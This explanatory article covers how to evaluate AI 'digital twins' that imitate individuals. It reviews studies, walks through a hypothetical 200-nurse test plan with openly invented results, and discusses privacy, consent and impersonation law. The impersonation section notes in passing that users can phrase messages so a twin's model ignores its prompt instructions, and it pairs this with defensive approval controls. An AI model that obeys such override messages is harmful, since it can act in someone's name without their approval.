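Twins can also roughly reproduce the average difference between two versions of an experiment without matching individual people's answers. In a classic experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins. But Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.003 between people's answers and their twins' answers within each version. A researcher could use the twins to help decide which experiment to run, but not as substitutes for its participants.

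Richer profiles do not reliably make a model more accurate. Wang and colleagues had six models estimate how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The prompts gave a person's party alone, nine facts including party, or a written summary of a much longer profile. Compared with party alone, the summary lowered GPT-5.4's average error from 26.1 to 23.7 points but raised Qwen3.8's from 23.8 to 29.2. A correction based on 115 people's answers reduced GPT-5.4's error to about 7 points with any of the three profiles.

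Those errors were measured against an earlier survey of different people, so some of the error may come from real differences between the samples. The comparison between profiles still suggests that someone who wants to measure a difference between groups should spend the money on human answers before collecting longer profiles.

### Predicting one person or writing in their voice

To predict Denise's answer, a model needs a record that covers what she bases it on. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) separates two causes of error: the record may lack the information the person used, or the twin may reason differently from the person. A builder can tell them apart by asking a few people why they answered as they did, then looking for those reasons in their records. If the reasons are missing, a better prompt won't help.

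Making a model sound like someone doesn't necessarily make it judge like them. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, built AI twins of 710 people and had the twins hold simulated first conversations with each other. The conversations predicted how much the real pairs had liked each other, with a correlation of 0.28. Training the twins on their owners' speech and steering them towards their owners' personalities did not improve the predictions. In a later, exploratory round it made them worse, partly because the trained twins kept repeating whole sentences.

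For prose, the best judges are people who know the writer. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which someone chats with two hidden players and decides which one is a particular friend. Their system imitated one author using a personality test, an autobiography and retrieval from ten years of the author's messages. Friends picked the system over another friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. There were too few rounds to distinguish either result from guessing.

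The friends' comments are more useful to a builder than the scores. The friends noticed too many emojis, the same "Yo bruh" three times, and a failure to push back when insulted. Strangers couldn't have noticed that last problem, so their approval is weak evidence of whether Denise's friends would accept an imitation of her.

### A test plan for 200 people

Experience is a poor substitute for testing a method. In a survey reported in the Columbia team's *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 68 academics, managers and students predicted the results of experiments less accurately for digital twins than for people.

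Suppose the union wants twins that can give individual members' views on new proposals. It recruits 200 nurses, who each answer 20 questions on each of six topics: workload, pay, management, training, staffing rules and technology.

1. Split the data by topic. Answers on the first four topics go into each nurse's record, and all 40 questions on staffing rules and technology are for testing. The nurses answer those 40 again two weeks later.
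2. Set 50 nurses aside for development. The builder tries out prompts on them by hiding their answers about pay, and uses their test answers only to find the usual answer to each question. The other 150 are for the final test.
3. Choose the baselines: the usual answer for everyone, an empty prompt, demographics only, and the record of another nurse who fits the same description.
4. Write down the pass marks and fix the model, prompts and calculations before looking at any of the 150 nurses' test answers. Ye and colleagues did this for their main test and sealed the twins' predictions before loading the real ratings.
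5. Run every method five times, average the five answers for each nurse, and calculate the scores.

Giving the model the other nurse's record tests whether a gain comes from information about the particular person being imitated. When Ye and colleagues told each twin the average rating that the person it imitated had given past conversation partners, the twins' ratings correlated 0.284 with those people's ratings. When the twins were given someone else's average instead, the correlation fell to 0.005.

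The pass marks should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Here, the union requires accuracy at least 0.02 above demographics, a correlation of at least 0.30 across people, and a correlation of at least 0.20 among nurses who share a description. It sets no mark for spread, because good guesses about individuals vary less than real answers do. A union that wanted a realistic range of opinions would need to set one.

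With 150 nurses, a correlation of 0.20 on one question has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.35. The union therefore averages over all 40 questions and calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling nurses. These are the invented results:

| | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer for everyone | 0.80 | None | None |
| Empty prompt | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
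| Demographics | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Similar nurse's record | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Nurse's own record | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Pass mark | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The nurses' own second answers have an accuracy of 0.86, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the twins as 93% as accurate as the nurses. The twins also pass the accuracy mark, but giving everyone the usual answer is equally accurate and needs no model. The twins fail both tests of individuality, and using a similar nurse's record works just as well. The model learned from the records how nurses in this union tend to answer, which corrected its average, but it learned almost nothing about which nurses disagree.

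The union shouldn't let these twins speak for individual members. It could interview some of the nurses about their reasons, add the missing subjects to the records and test again. The new test should use new people, because if the union kept adjusting the twins to the same 150, they would eventually match those people's answers by chance. Even if the twins passed, the result would apply only to similar questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which tested its method on product prices, claims success for new people and new products but not for other subjects.

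The same pattern occurs with real data. In the Facebook study by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, which amounts to an accuracy of 0.88. But Gemma and Llama had a lower error, 0.47, without reading any posts.

### Mistakes that make a twin look better

If the test questions ask about things already in the record, the twin's score drops sharply when the builder removes a whole topic from the record and tests the twin on it.

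When a test subject is famous, a prompt that contains only the person's name scores high. The model's knowledge of well-known products and events causes a similar problem. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) compares personas' ratings of real items with their ratings of similar invented ones. The ratings differed even though the prompts described people who knew nothing about the items.

That study also shows how a single metric can hide errors. For items with a bad reputation, the average difference between real and invented ones was close to zero because two opposite errors cancelled. The difference was −0.36 for direct questions about a documented hazard and +0.44 for indirect ones. A builder can find such errors by breaking the results down by type of question and by group.

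Repeated samples are easy to mistake for different people. Five runs for each of 150 nurses produce 750 rows of data but describe only 150 people. Treating each row as a separate person makes the confidence intervals about 2.2 times (√5) too narrow. An interval that keeps shrinking as the builder adds runs without recruiting anyone is a sign of this mistake.

### What a closer copy demands of the person

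A better imitation of Denise requires more private information about her, and usually about other people too. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used contained 434,085 messages, of which the author had sent only 38.9%. It involved 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to its use. Preparing it also meant rereading conversations with former partners and with friends who had since died.

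The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts what people do with their own correspondence for purely personal purposes. Wellyanto and colleagues think this exemption is unlikely to cover a research system, and an employer that builds a twin of Denise probably can't rely on it either. The issue became more urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected that the other person in each conversation gets no notice and can't opt out.

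A builder can reduce the problem by keeping only the messages Denise sent and removing names from them, but the model then can't see what she was replying to.

Denise's own consent should specify what the twin may do, who may use it, and when the builder will delete her records and any adapter trained on them. Her agreement to let a model draft her emails doesn't cover answering surveys in her name. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a lawsuit over the limits of consent. A content creator says she agreed to be a brand ambassador for the company EBY, and that it then used AI to make a video of her partially nude.

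Impersonation takes no special equipment. Wellyanto and colleagues built their system without fine-tuning, and 14 of the 20 friends did not suspect that they had been chatting with an AI. Instructions in a prompt can't reliably limit what a twin does, because users can write messages that get the model to ignore them. The software around the model should therefore block payments, contracts and messages to new recipients until Denise approves them. People who receive an unusual request in her name should confirm it with her another way, such as by phone.

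The law gives Denise some protection. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 bans unauthorised use of a person's name, likeness or voice, including AI imitations. *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher file separate* (Entangled Text, November 2026) reports that Elvis Presley's rights holders invoked the act in a lawsuit against the AI music company Suno. But the act defines a voice as a sound, so it probably wouldn't cover a program that copied how Denise writes unless the program also used her name or picture. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a takedown procedure for unauthorised clones, modelled on the one for online copyright infringement.
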